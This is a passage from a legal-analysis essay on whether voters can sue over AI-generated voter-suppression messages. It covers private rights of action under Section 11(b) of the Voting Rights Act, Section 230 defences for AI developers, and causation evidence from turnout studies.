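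The Justice Department's enforcement choices can change with the administration. In January 2025 it sued Houston County, Georgia, under Section 2 of the act, which forbids racially discriminatory voting practices. It dropped its claims on March 24, according to the county's *County Defendants' Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss Complaint-in-Intervention* (2025). That left only a complaint by two residents who had joined the case. The county argued that private people could not enforce Section 2. In *Driver v. Houston County Board of Elections* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia rejected that argument, so the residents could continue without the department.

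Katz (2024), in *Curbing Private Enforcement of the Voting Rights Act*, found that private plaintiffs took part in 96.4% of the Section 2 claims that had produced published opinions since 1982, and were the only plaintiffs in 86.7%. Sometimes the alleged wrongdoer is the federal government. The Brennan Center's *NAACP, et al. v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security, et al* (2026) describes a suit that the Justice Department was unlikely to bring, in which unions and civil rights groups feared federal intimidation of voters in the midterms.

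### What the New Hampshire court assumed

In a footnote to her October 2025 *Report and Recommendation*, Magistrate Judge Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that private parties may enforce Section 11(b). Lingo had disputed the point, but it settled before anyone ruled on its motion. Judge McAuliffe did not address the issue when he ruled on the motion by Life and Voice Broadcasting, and Kramer filed nothing.

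The footnote cites trial court rulings on both sides. In *Krabach v. King County* (2023), a federal court in Washington State found that Section 11(b) implies a private right of action, but in *Smith v. Montgomery County* (2025), a federal court in Alabama found that it does not. Neither ruling binds a court in New Hampshire, so the next robocall defendant who contests a suit there can raise the issue again.

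### How courts look for an unwritten right to sue

Congress can expressly grant a private right of action, as it did in the TCPA and as the deceptive-practices bill would do. If a statute does not expressly grant one, plaintiffs must show that Congress implied it. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) requires them to show that the provision gives rights to a particular class of people and that Congress intended those people to be able to enforce them in court.

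In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test strictly in *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd*, ruling six to three that an investor could not sue under part of a law on investment companies. The majority wrote that a law's wording does not create a private right if it focuses "on the person regulated rather than the individuals protected". It also treated an agency's broad enforcement powers as a reason not to allow private suits.

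Private plaintiffs face two difficulties under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act. The section is written about the person who must not intimidate, and Section 12(d) gives enforcement to the Attorney General. But Section 11(b) also identifies whom it protects, "any person for voting or attempting to vote", and other sections mention private suits. Section 3 refers to proceedings that "an aggrieved person" brings to enforce the voting guarantees of the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments, and Section 14 lets courts award legal fees to a winning party "other than the United States".

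In *Andrews v. D'Souza* (2023), the plaintiff passed the first half of the test but failed the second. Mark Andrews had legally put his own ballot and those of his wife and three adult children into a drop box in 2020. The film *2000 Mules* used footage of him as evidence of election fraud, and he said that he and his family had received violent threats. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that Section 11(b) creates rights. But it dismissed the claim because the act's references to private suits cover only provisions that enforce the two amendments, and Andrews had not shown that Section 11(b) was one of them.

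The objection has some force, because the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments restrain governments and Section 11(b) also restrains private people. Katz answers that Congress thought it was enforcing those amendments. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and sponsored the bill, told the House in July 1965 that Section 11(b) was primarily an exercise of the power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, and that the Fourteenth would support it too.

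Since then the Supreme Court has taken a narrower view of that power. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), it struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers. Section 11(b) would probably survive a similar challenge, at least for federal elections, because the Constitution separately lets Congress regulate those. But the private right to sue could disappear if it depends on the two amendments. Katz argues that courts should ask what Congress understood in 1965 and 1975, when it wrote the relevant provisions, but concedes that the current justices are unlikely to agree.

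### The narrowing of the rest of the act

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven mostly Midwestern states, has restricted private suits more than any other circuit. In November 2023 it held that Section 2 gives private parties no right to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in the Rights of Private Individuals to Enforce Section 2* (2024). Plaintiffs then relied on Section 1983, a separate civil-rights statute that lets people sue state and local officials. The court rejected that approach 2–1 in May 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *8th Circuit blocks 'backup theory' for enforcing Voting Rights Act*.

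Two months later the Eighth Circuit reached the same result on Section 208, which lets voters who are disabled or cannot read choose someone to help them vote. The court wrote that the provision is "silent as to who can enforce it", in a passage quoted by the commentary site Balls & Strikes. Another passage, quoted in the New Hampshire footnote, is more worrying for robocall plaintiffs. In it, the court said that Sections 208, 11 and 12 together show that Congress left enforcement to the Attorney General. The case was not about intimidation, but that passage would make it hard for a trial judge in Iowa or Missouri to allow a private claim under Section 11(b). Voters there might do better to sue a software company in its home state, where the Eighth Circuit's decisions do not bind the court.

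The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether private parties may enforce Section 2, a question raised in cases from Mississippi and North Dakota. The Mississippi appeal sought to overturn a ruling that private parties may do so (*SBEC v. MS NAACP Jurisdictional Statement*, 2025). On May 18, 2026, the court sent both cases back to the lower courts to reconsider after *Louisiana v. Callais*, its April decision weakening Section 2's protections in redistricting, according to OPB's *The Supreme Court avoids taking up a fight over Voting Rights Act* (2026).

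The order cancelled the Eighth Circuit's 2025 judgment on Section 1983 without deciding whether it was right. Justice Jackson dissented, pointing out that *Callais* had not dealt with who may sue, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket entry for *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians v. Howe* (2025). She would have reversed the Eighth Circuit immediately, relying on *Morse v. Republican Party of Virginia* (1996), in which the Supreme Court let private plaintiffs enforce the act's poll-tax provision.

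On June 22 the justices declined to review the Section 208 ruling, so it stands in the seven states. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026) reports that they gave no reason and that the Eighth Circuit was still the only appeals court to break with decades of precedent on private suits. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so other circuits can still disagree.

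In *Get Loud Arkansas v. Jester* (March 31, 2026), the Eighth Circuit upheld an order that private plaintiffs had won against an Arkansas rule requiring handwritten signatures on voter-registration forms (opinion attached to Nkwonta's 2026 *Citation of Supplemental Authority* in a Florida case). But the plaintiffs sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not the Voting Rights Act, and used Section 1983 to enforce it. The state's lawyer conceded at oral argument that they could do this, so the judges accepted the point as unchallenged. The concession would not help anyone sue Kramer or a voice-cloning company, since Section 1983 is a remedy against people who exercise government power.

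### Morley's argument from Section 12

In *Section 12 as a Guide to Private Rights of Action* (February 2026), the election-law scholar Michael Morley offers a different reason to doubt private claims. Section 12 makes it a crime to deprive someone of a "right secured by" certain sections of the act, and Morley argues that this list identifies the provisions that create individual rights. By his reading, Sections 2 to 5 and Section 10 probably create individual rights, and Section 11(b) does not.

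The argument is damaging because it challenges plaintiffs on the half of the *Sandoval* test they usually win, which is whether the statute creates rights. Even the *Andrews* judge accepted that Section 11(b) creates them. The argument also does not depend on opposing all private suits, since Morley thinks private plaintiffs can probably enforce several other sections, preferably through Section 1983.

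Morley finds further support in a 1968 amendment. When Congress passed the act in 1965, the criminal parts of Section 12 mentioned Section 11(b), and one of them included it among the provisions that secure rights. Congress deleted those mentions in the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which Morley takes as confirmation that Section 11(b) does not belong with the provisions that create rights.

Congress may have deleted the old criminal penalty simply because the same 1968 law created a new federal crime of using force or threats of force to interfere with voting and other protected activities, without meaning to change anyone's civil rights. If so, the 1965 wording is better evidence of what Congress thought Section 11(b) did, and it favours the voters.

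Katz wrote before Morley, but part of her essay answers his argument. She argues that Congress left out an express right to sue because it thought one unnecessary. In *Allen v. State Board of Elections* (1969), the Supreme Court let private plaintiffs enforce Section 5 of the act, which did not mention private suits, because the act's purpose required it. Congress amended the act in 1970, 1975 and 1982 without objecting to that decision. Yoda (2026) goes further in *Don't Forget the Aggrieved*, arguing that the act's text expressly lets private plaintiffs enforce Section 2.

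The historical case for private suits is stronger than the case against them, but it may not decide the matter. In *FS Credit*, the majority said that the court had abandoned its generous approach of the 1960s and that judges should look to a statute's text and structure. A court that follows that method could accept everything Katz says about Congress's expectations and still rule against the voters.

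### Whether a civic group has been injured

Even if private suits are allowed in principle, each plaintiff needs standing, which in federal court requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order can remedy. The three New Hampshire voters had received the call, but the League of Women Voters had not, so it based its standing on the staff time and money it spent telling voters that voting in the primary would not affect their ability to vote in November.

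In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" and must show that the defendant interfered with its core activities. Get Loud Arkansas met that test easily because the signature rule had outlawed the online tool it used to register voters.

The League's claim was weaker, since Kramer had not stopped it from doing anything. Saint-Marc at first concluded that the League's two organisations lacked standing to seek an order about future calls. McAuliffe disagreed. He described it as a "close and difficult call" but thought the complaint had "plausibly (if barely)" alleged enough. He accepted that combating voter suppression was one of the League's core functions and that the calls had impaired that function.

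That reasoning would help a group that had to correct an AI system's false warnings to voters. A group that only published a report criticising the system would have a much harder time. Individual recipients are safer plaintiffs, but someone must first find them if the messages were sent in private chat groups or chatbot conversations.

### Why the court refused an early injunction

The plaintiffs had requested a nationwide preliminary injunction against spoofed calls and texts, AI-generated calls that impersonated people without written consent, and mass communications that broke any applicable law.

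Saint-Marc recommended denying the injunction in September 2024, and McAuliffe denied it on March 27, 2025, nearly five months after the 2024 presidential election. Except on standing, he agreed with her reasoning that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction and that their request was too vague.

Saint-Marc found irreparable harm when she recommended the permanent injunction against Kramer, reasoning that his lack of remorse made a repeat likely and that money cannot make up for interference with the right to vote. A developer would usually be in a better position than Kramer to argue that the harm was unlikely to recur. It could make that argument if it had closed the customer's account and blocked the cloned voice.

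### What a successful plaintiff can get

The Voting Rights Act lets the Attorney General seek injunctions and similar orders to enforce Section 11(b), but it doesn't set an amount that a violator owes each voter. The court awarded all the money in the judgment against Kramer under the TCPA and the two New Hampshire laws.

Saint-Marc noted that Section 11(b) does not expressly authorise private injunctions either. She assumed that any private injunction under it would go no further than one under the TCPA. The Voting Rights claim may have shaped the wording of her ban on coercive robocalls, but the plaintiffs could have won most of the other relief without it.

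Legal fees may matter more to a company. If private plaintiffs can use Section 14, a developer that lost could have to pay the other side's lawyers as well as its own, even if no voter received damages.

### Other ways to sue

The Ku Klux Klan Act avoids the dispute over who may sue because it expressly lets injured people recover damages from conspirators. Andrews still had a claim under it after he lost his Section 11(b) claim. In October 2025 the judge sent the Klan Act claim and his defamation claim towards trial, according to *Court affirms core claims in Andrews v. D'Souza* (2025), a statement from Protect Democracy, which represents him.

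The same case shows why the Klan Act is hard to use against a supplier. The judge dismissed the claim against the film's producer, Salem Media, and the publisher of the accompanying book because, although they had agreed to publish and promote the work, Andrews had not plausibly alleged that they had agreed to intimidate anyone.

The TCPA also has an express private right of action, but it does not cover a fake image posted online or a chatbot's answer to a voter's question.

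Some states have passed their own voting rights acts. New York's 2022 law forbids intimidation and the knowing use of deceptive communications to interfere with voting. It lets affected voters, certain organisations and the state attorney general sue, and courts can award damages or extra time to vote. Unlike Section 11(b), it also makes people who aid a violation liable. A developer would argue that selling ordinary access to a model is not aid, but a plaintiff in New York could at least base a claim on the statute's text.

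State attorneys general can act without waiting for the Supreme Court. They can sue over a pattern of unlawful calls under the TCPA, and they can also bring claims under their states' consumer-protection and election laws. Relying on Section 11(b) alone is risky for them because Section 12(d) names only the federal Attorney General.

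## Does Section 230 protect the company whose model made the message?

Even a voter with a right to sue may lose because of Section 230. Congress passed it in 1996 because, under court rulings, an online service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed. The law overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could defeat a claim under New York's voting rights act or a state's consumer-protection law. It also applies to federal civil claims, including those under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act. But it has no effect on federal criminal law, according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), so a company could not use it as a defence against a federal prosecution for voter intimidation.

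The federal appeals court whose territory includes New Hampshire set out the usual test in *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007). A defendant has to meet three conditions:

- it provides or uses an "interactive computer service";
- the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue;
- the information came from "another information content provider".

Most AI companies would meet the first condition, which requires a service that lets many users access a computer server. A company that publishes a model for people to run on their own machines might not, because those users don't connect to its servers.

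The second condition excludes claims from Section 230's protection if they do not depend on the message's content. In *Nunes v. Twitter* (2016), a federal judge in California let a plaintiff sue Twitter under the TCPA over unwanted text messages, because the act forbids such texts whether their content is "bad or good, harmful or harmless". He compared the claim to suing a delivery person for noisily throwing a newspaper at the door. Lingo, the phone carrier in the New Hampshire case, accordingly raised Section 230 against the plaintiffs' election claims.

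The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, also asks whether the duty the defendant allegedly broke would require it to monitor other people's content. If so, Section 230 bars the claim. A voter suing a voice-cloning company would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the company should have checked the speaker's consent than that it should have spotted a suspicious script. The company can check consent without reading the customer's script, although it might reply that the uploaded voice sample is itself a customer's content.

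### Who created the content

The third condition is the hardest to apply to AI. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a message can have several creators. Kramer wrote his whole script, but that does not settle whether the company whose software turned it into speech helped create the recording.

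In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop content, and so loses Section 230 protection for it, if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. If any contribution counted, Section 230 would protect almost nobody, since every website does something to what its users post. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings they saw. Housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The court found that Roommates.com had contributed materially by requiring the answers and filtering by them, but the site kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

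The judges' example shows that deleting a single word can be a material contribution. A site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a post saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the deletion makes the post defamatory.

In an earlier case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), someone created a fake dating profile of an actress. She argued that the dating site had helped create it by supplying detailed questions and multiple-choice answers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, distinguishing between "neutral tools" and actual creation, according to a Daily Journal survey of Section 230 rulings.

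The federal appeals court in New York adopted the material-contribution test in 2016, in a case against LeadClick, which managed a network of online marketers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), a law firm, explained that LeadClick had recruited and paid marketers who used fake news sites, and had suggested edits to those sites. The court found that this went far beyond neutral assistance. Voice Broadcasting would have had trouble with that precedent, because it allegedly suggested and added a sentence to Kramer's recording.

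### The robocall companies' defence

Message Communications sent the 2020 robocall in which Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman spread false warnings about voting by mail. New York's attorney general sued Wohl, Burkman, the company, and its chief executive, Robert Mahanian. Message argued that it had only carried the call and that Section 230 protected it.

In September 2021, Judge Marrero refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the Section 230 defence at that stage for two reasons quoted in Law & Crime's *Telecom That Sent Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman's 'Intimidating' Robocalls*. First, it was not yet clear that Message was an interactive computer service, since customers uploaded audio to its website but the public received it by phone. Second, even if it was one, the attorney general had sufficiently alleged that the defendants were "more than a passive publisher or neutral intermediary".

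Marrero also found it plausible that Mahanian knew what the call was for. In August 2020 Burkman had emailed him that a cheque was on its way and "then we attack". Message's alleged failure to check whether the recording was accurate or lawful did not help it, because a person can know what a recording says without knowing whether it is legal.

That knowledge mattered to whether Message had broken the voting laws, but it is a weak argument against Section 230 protection. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally held that a service keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a post is unlawful. Marrero's second reason therefore holds only if Message did more than know about the scheme, for example by helping to shape the message. No court decided whether it had. Message settled in August 2022, according to Our Time Press, which reprinted the attorney general's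 announcement.

Under the settlement, Message had to screen election robocalls before sending them and check new customers for a publicly reported history of fraud, according to JD Supra's *AG James Fines Robocall Company for Allegedly Harassing Black Voters*. It also gave 200,000 minutes of calls to a nonpartisan voter-protection group and paid $50,000 for the about 5,500 New Yorkers who had received the robocall, or roughly $9 each.

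In *United States of America v. Stratics Networks Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California permanently dismissed the federal government's claim that Stratics knowingly helped telemarketers break the rules. Stratics put recorded messages straight into people's voicemail, including more than 23 million from a company selling debt relief. The judge held that Stratics was an interactive computer service under Section 230 because its customers used its servers, even though the public listened by phone. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyers how Stratics could identify unlawful voicemails without reviewing their content, and they offered no method.

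*Stratics* weakens claims against companies that only deliver suppressive messages, and it shows that the Section 230 defence can succeed against the federal government in a civil case. The main difference from the Message case is that nobody accused Stratics of joining its customer's plan. Neither ruling binds other courts.

In New Hampshire, Lingo relied on *Stratics*. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Herring, Nicely, Wolverton and colleagues (2024), replied in *Response to Motion to Dismiss* that the voters had only answered their landlines and had never used a server. They added that Lingo was an ordinary telephone carrier, and that Congress had regulated such carriers in the same 1996 legislation that created Section 230, without giving them its protection.

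They also argued that Lingo had helped to develop the calls by vouching for 3,978 of them with an A-level label. This stretches the word "develop", because the label made the calls look genuine without changing their content. But the label was Lingo's own statement, so Section 230 should not protect Lingo from a claim about the label. The court apparently never ruled on any of this, because Lingo settled.

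### Whether a model writes or only converts

The robocall companies carried recordings that somebody else had made. An AI developer's software makes something new, and many lawyers think this puts it outside Section 230. The two people who wrote the law, former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, take the same view of chatbots. *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Cox told Brown so, and Wyden took that position in 2023. Their view is informative, but courts interpret the words Congress enacted and give little weight to what legislators say decades later.

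In February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can write poetry and polemics, which is "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (GZERO Media). Those verbs come from Section 230's list of what protected software may do. The court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark is only a clue to one justice's thinking.

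Those who think Section 230 protects the company can cite the same list, which also includes software that organises, reorganises or translates content. They can argue that the user supplies the information and the company supplies a sophisticated converter, because a model responds only to a user's request and builds its answer from patterns in text that other people wrote. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend the protection as far as they could, and that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".

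In the Daily Journal in February 2026, the lawyer Krista Baughman argued that a false statement that did not exist before the chatbot produced it cannot be someone else's information. She borrowed Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and the law still holds them responsible for what they say. Her reading is the better one when a model invents a fact, but it is less convincing when the user dictates the falsehood and the model only changes its form.

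Two rulings on fraudulent advertisements give the best indication so far of how judges may decide this question. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over Facebook and Instagram ads that had lured them into buying nearly worthless shares, which the scammers then sold. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to promote an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced its words without the scammers' input, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

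The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed claims by people who alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. The scammers had created the ads and decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses. Goldman (2026) suggests in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* could be read to protect material that a model repeats word for word but not material that it newly generates.

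*Bouck* also bears on whether a company "knows" what its software has reviewed. Meta said that its review of the ads was automated, so no employee had noticed the fraud. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to automate the review and so could not plead ignorance. Goldman, a law professor who usually defends Section 230, called this treatment superficial. If other judges followed Seeborg's reasoning, a voice company whose automatic check had flagged a script would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

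The investors lost in June. Because they had argued that Meta helped write the false statements, their case became one about Meta's own statements concerning securities, and a federal law bars such suits under state law. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. The securities law doesn't apply to elections, but a voter who proved that a chatbot's words were the company's own could face a similar problem, because the company would then have a stronger claim that the First Amendment protects those words.

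*Bouck* concerned Meta's advertising business, not a company whose main product is a model. Searches in early December 2026 found no court ruling on whether Section 230 protects the maker of a chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under defamation law rather than Section 230, after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. Judge Conway's decision in *Garcia* was not based on Section 230 either. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring described the protection of products that transform or summarise content as a question of "first impression", one that courts had yet to decide.

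### Four ways a company can be involved

A social network that hosts a suppressive message has the strongest defence. If a user uploads a fake notice that a polling place has closed, the network did not create it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 still applied when Facebook's algorithms suggested Hamas content to users. In a 2024 case against X, a court ruled that a platform also keeps the protection when it uses AI to moderate posts.

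The defence is less secure in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for those states held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child was the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not cover it. By that reasoning, a network that recommended a fake polling notice to voters in Philadelphia could be liable for the recommendation, if the voters had a valid claim.

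Section 230 is harder to apply to a voice-cloning tool that reads out a customer's script. If the script gives a false election date and the customer chooses an ordinary synthetic voice, the voice adds nothing to the lie, so the company could reasonably compare its software to the dating site's questionnaire in *Carafano*.

The company has a weaker defense if the impersonation is what makes the message unlawful. One of the New Hampshire laws that Kramer broke forbids misrepresenting the origin of certain political calls, and the cloned voice was a large part of the misrepresentation. A voter would compare the clone to the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com*, because the software helped make the call unlawful. The company would cite *Suddeth* and say that the customer chose whose likeness to use. The voter seems to have the better argument, since the scammers in *Suddeth* supplied finished ads,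 whereas a voice company generates the false voice on its own servers. But the customer provided the words and picked the victim, and a judge could find that decisive.

A chatbot that writes the false message on request contributes more. If a user asks for 20 text messages telling Democrats to vote on Wednesday, the user supplied the false date and the chatbot wrote the messages. Under Seeborg's reasoning, the company would have created the wording. The company could answer that only the date is unlawful, and that improving the prose, like correcting the spelling, is not a material contribution. That answer would fail if the user had asked for messages that would keep Democrats at home and the chatbot had made up the false date.

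Section 230 offers the least protection when the chatbot's falsehood did not come from the user. A voter who asks for the registration deadline has supplied no false information, so the company has to trace the error to another source, such as an outdated county web page. If the chatbot quoted that page word for word, the company would resemble a search engine and could have a good defence. If the chatbot misread a correct page or produced the date from memory, the error would have originated with the chatbot.

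The voter with the wrong deadline thus faces the weakest Section 230 defence, but is also the one whom the other laws help least.

One company can have more than one of these roles. Meta hosts advertisements and also offers a tool that writes them, so a court could protect it as the host of a false voting notice but still hold it liable for the text its tool produced.

### Raising the defence early

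Section 230 has been especially valuable to companies because it often ends a case before the plaintiff can demand documents or question employees. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges in recent generative-AI cases seem more reluctant to apply it that early. When a court refuses, the company wants to appeal immediately.

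The Ninth Circuit closed off that route on August 10, 2026. Meta faced thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram had addictive designs and inadequate safeguards for young users. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, and Meta appealed before trial. A litigant can do that if the law gives it immunity from suit, a right not to face trial, because a trial would take away that right. Meta relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought" to claim this immunity.

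The three judges unanimously dismissed the appeal. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after a final judgment. They reasoned that the words Meta relied on only displace inconsistent state laws, and that Congress is explicit when it wants to grant immunity from suit. They acknowledged that their court had sometimes used "immunity" loosely in earlier cases. A federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

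A company can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a claim under Section 230, and can request permission for an early appeal if the judge refuses. Meta once requested this permission, and the judge denied it. The change matters for AI because OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. If voters survived a motion to dismiss there, they could obtain internal records showing, for example, whether a filter had flagged a script, before any appeals court considered the defence.

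Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) criticised the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. She argued that services without Meta's resources would have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and would remove users' speech to avoid them. The cost is a real concern for a small voice-cloning start-up, which might settle a weak claim because it could not afford to litigate to a final judgment.

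State courts follow their own rules on appeals. Massachusetts' highest court let Meta appeal immediately in a similar case, then held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about compulsive use by children and deceptive statements about safety. Meta included the ruling in its *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), filed with the U.S. Supreme Court.

### The Buffalo shooting case

New York's highest court mostly avoided clarifying the Section 230 defence when it had the chance in November 2026. The case arose from a 2022 shooting in Buffalo, where a gunman who believed in the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory killed ten people. Victims' families and survivors sued social media companies, alleging that their addictive platforms had radicalised him. All the companies won, but three judges joined a short majority opinion, one agreed in a separate opinion, and three dissented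 in part, according to *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026).

The court upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid Section 230 by attacking addictive features, but they identified none on those services. Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit won because the majority held that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to blame on the platforms' design. A footnote limited that conclusion to cases in which the design allegedly harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly.

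Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the outcome, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged a harmful, addictive design. She also doubted that the court's 2011 test for Section 230, which protects "traditional editorial functions", could settle whether the law covers what modern platforms do. Together with the dissent, her opinion suggests that New York's courts may be open to claims about how a product works, so an AI developer there could not safely assume that Section 230 would defeat a claim over a missing consent check. The developer might have a better chance arguing that a customer's crime broke the chain of causation, although faking a politician's voice is a far more predictable use of voice-cloning software than a massacre is of a social network.

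### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could end the uncertainty by excluding generative AI from Section 230. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who later co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, introduced a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have removed Section 230's protection against civil and criminal claims involving a company's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In October 2025, Fortune reported that Hawley was still calling for full repeal of Section 230.

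A broadly worded exclusion from Section 230 for generative AI might expose a social network to liability for messages its users wrote, because the network uses the technology to moderate posts. An exclusion limited to content that a company's own model generated would still cover a chatbot that invents a voting deadline, without affecting ordinary hosting.

Neither version of the exclusion would make a developer liable by itself, because a voter would still have to show that the company broke some other law. An exclusion would help most with state-law claims such as negligence or defective design, which a company can now answer by arguing that Section 230 protects it. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still treated Section 230's application to AI developers as a question for the courts, so no such exclusion had become law by then.

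## Can a lost vote be traced to a developer?

To win compensation, a voter whose suit survives Section 230 normally has to prove two kinds of causation. Factual cause requires that the loss would not have happened without the company's wrong. Proximate cause requires the loss to be closely enough related to that wrong, which excludes remote or freakish consequences. The loss must also be of a kind that damages cover.

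Nobody has had to prove that the fake Biden call caused a lost vote, because the three voters who sued all recognised the fake and voted, and they collected only statutory damages. A voter suing a developer for negligence or a defective product could not rely on those statutes, which apply to people responsible for unlawful calls.

### Whether the message kept the voter at home

Voters misled by false instructions have better evidence than voters who were discouraged from voting. A woman who turns up to vote on Wednesday because a text message gave that date can show the text, and the locked polling place supports her account. A Democrat who heard Kramer's recording and stayed home would have to show that the recording was the reason, and the company's lawyers would check how many earlier primaries she had skipped to argue that she would have stayed home anyway.

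*Keeping Out the Vote* (Barton 2012) uses a standard model of voting that helps explain the difference. A person votes if pB + D > C, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of the preferred candidate winning, D is the satisfaction of voting and C is its cost. A false date raises C, because the voter has to work out which date is right. Kramer's script mainly targeted pB + D, with the claim that Democrats' votes made no difference in January.

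Barton ran an online mock election on a university campus alongside Virginia's 2009 election for governor, so that no one would lose a real vote, and offered a $1,000 lottery for those who took part. The study had 380 participants. About 12% of the control group voted, against about 6% of those who received an official-looking message with false information about the election's timing. With so few voters, the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.10, one-sided). Students in politics-related subjects were unaffected, and people whom Barton had warned about false messages voted at about the same rate as the control group.

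The evidence from real elections is larger in scale but harder to interpret. During Canada's 2011 federal election, opposition supporters reported automated calls falsely telling them that their polling place had moved. *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (Cornwall and Kessler, 2012) compares polling stations within each district, because the affected districts had closer races, which tend to attract more voters and would distort a simple comparison between districts. Stations with many opposition supporters lost about 3 percentage points more turnout in the 27 affected districts than similar stations did elsewhere, or roughly 2,500 votes per district, as expected if the calls worked.

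The estimate shrank sharply and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used later, longer lists of affected districts. They considered those lists less reliable because publicity might have prompted mistaken reports, but a sceptic could fairly call the result fragile. In a summary for VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*, they cautioned that they could not rule out differences in how hard the parties had campaigned, or determine how the calls had affected any particular district.

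Voters needed that kind of local proof when they asked the Federal Court of Canada to annul election results in *McEwing v. Attorney General of Canada* (2013). According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013), the court found that someone had committed fraud but saw no proof that it had prevented people from voting, so the results stood.

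The most detailed American study concerns Facebook ads before the 2016 election. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, had volunteers install software that recorded the ads they saw for about six weeks. They surveyed 10,441 of the volunteers and matched participants to official turnout records. After adjusting for 35 characteristics, they estimated that 65.89% of people who saw suppression ads voted, compared with 67.75% of those who did not. The 1.86-point gap is a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.059), but the gap was 17.3 points among non-White residents of mostly minority counties in battleground states, a group the ads targeted.

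A defence lawyer would exploit the study's limits. The researchers did not assign the ads at random, and they found no significant difference between people who had seen suppression ads and people who had seen only other political ads. They also defined suppression broadly, including ads that promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own party, which are ordinary campaign tactics.

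Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is of little use to an individual plaintiff. Of every 1,000 people who saw the ads, about 341 did not vote, and about 322 of those would have stayed home anyway. If the ads moved nobody to vote, the chance that they kept a given nonvoter from voting is about 5%, far below the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. The 17.3-point drop would not meet that standard either, unless more than about 83% of the group would have voted without the ads. Some courts use similar reasoning in drug and chemical cases, looking for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of an illness. A voter would therefore need evidence about her own decision, such as a message she sent a friend that evening about the call.

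### The case that the danger is overstated

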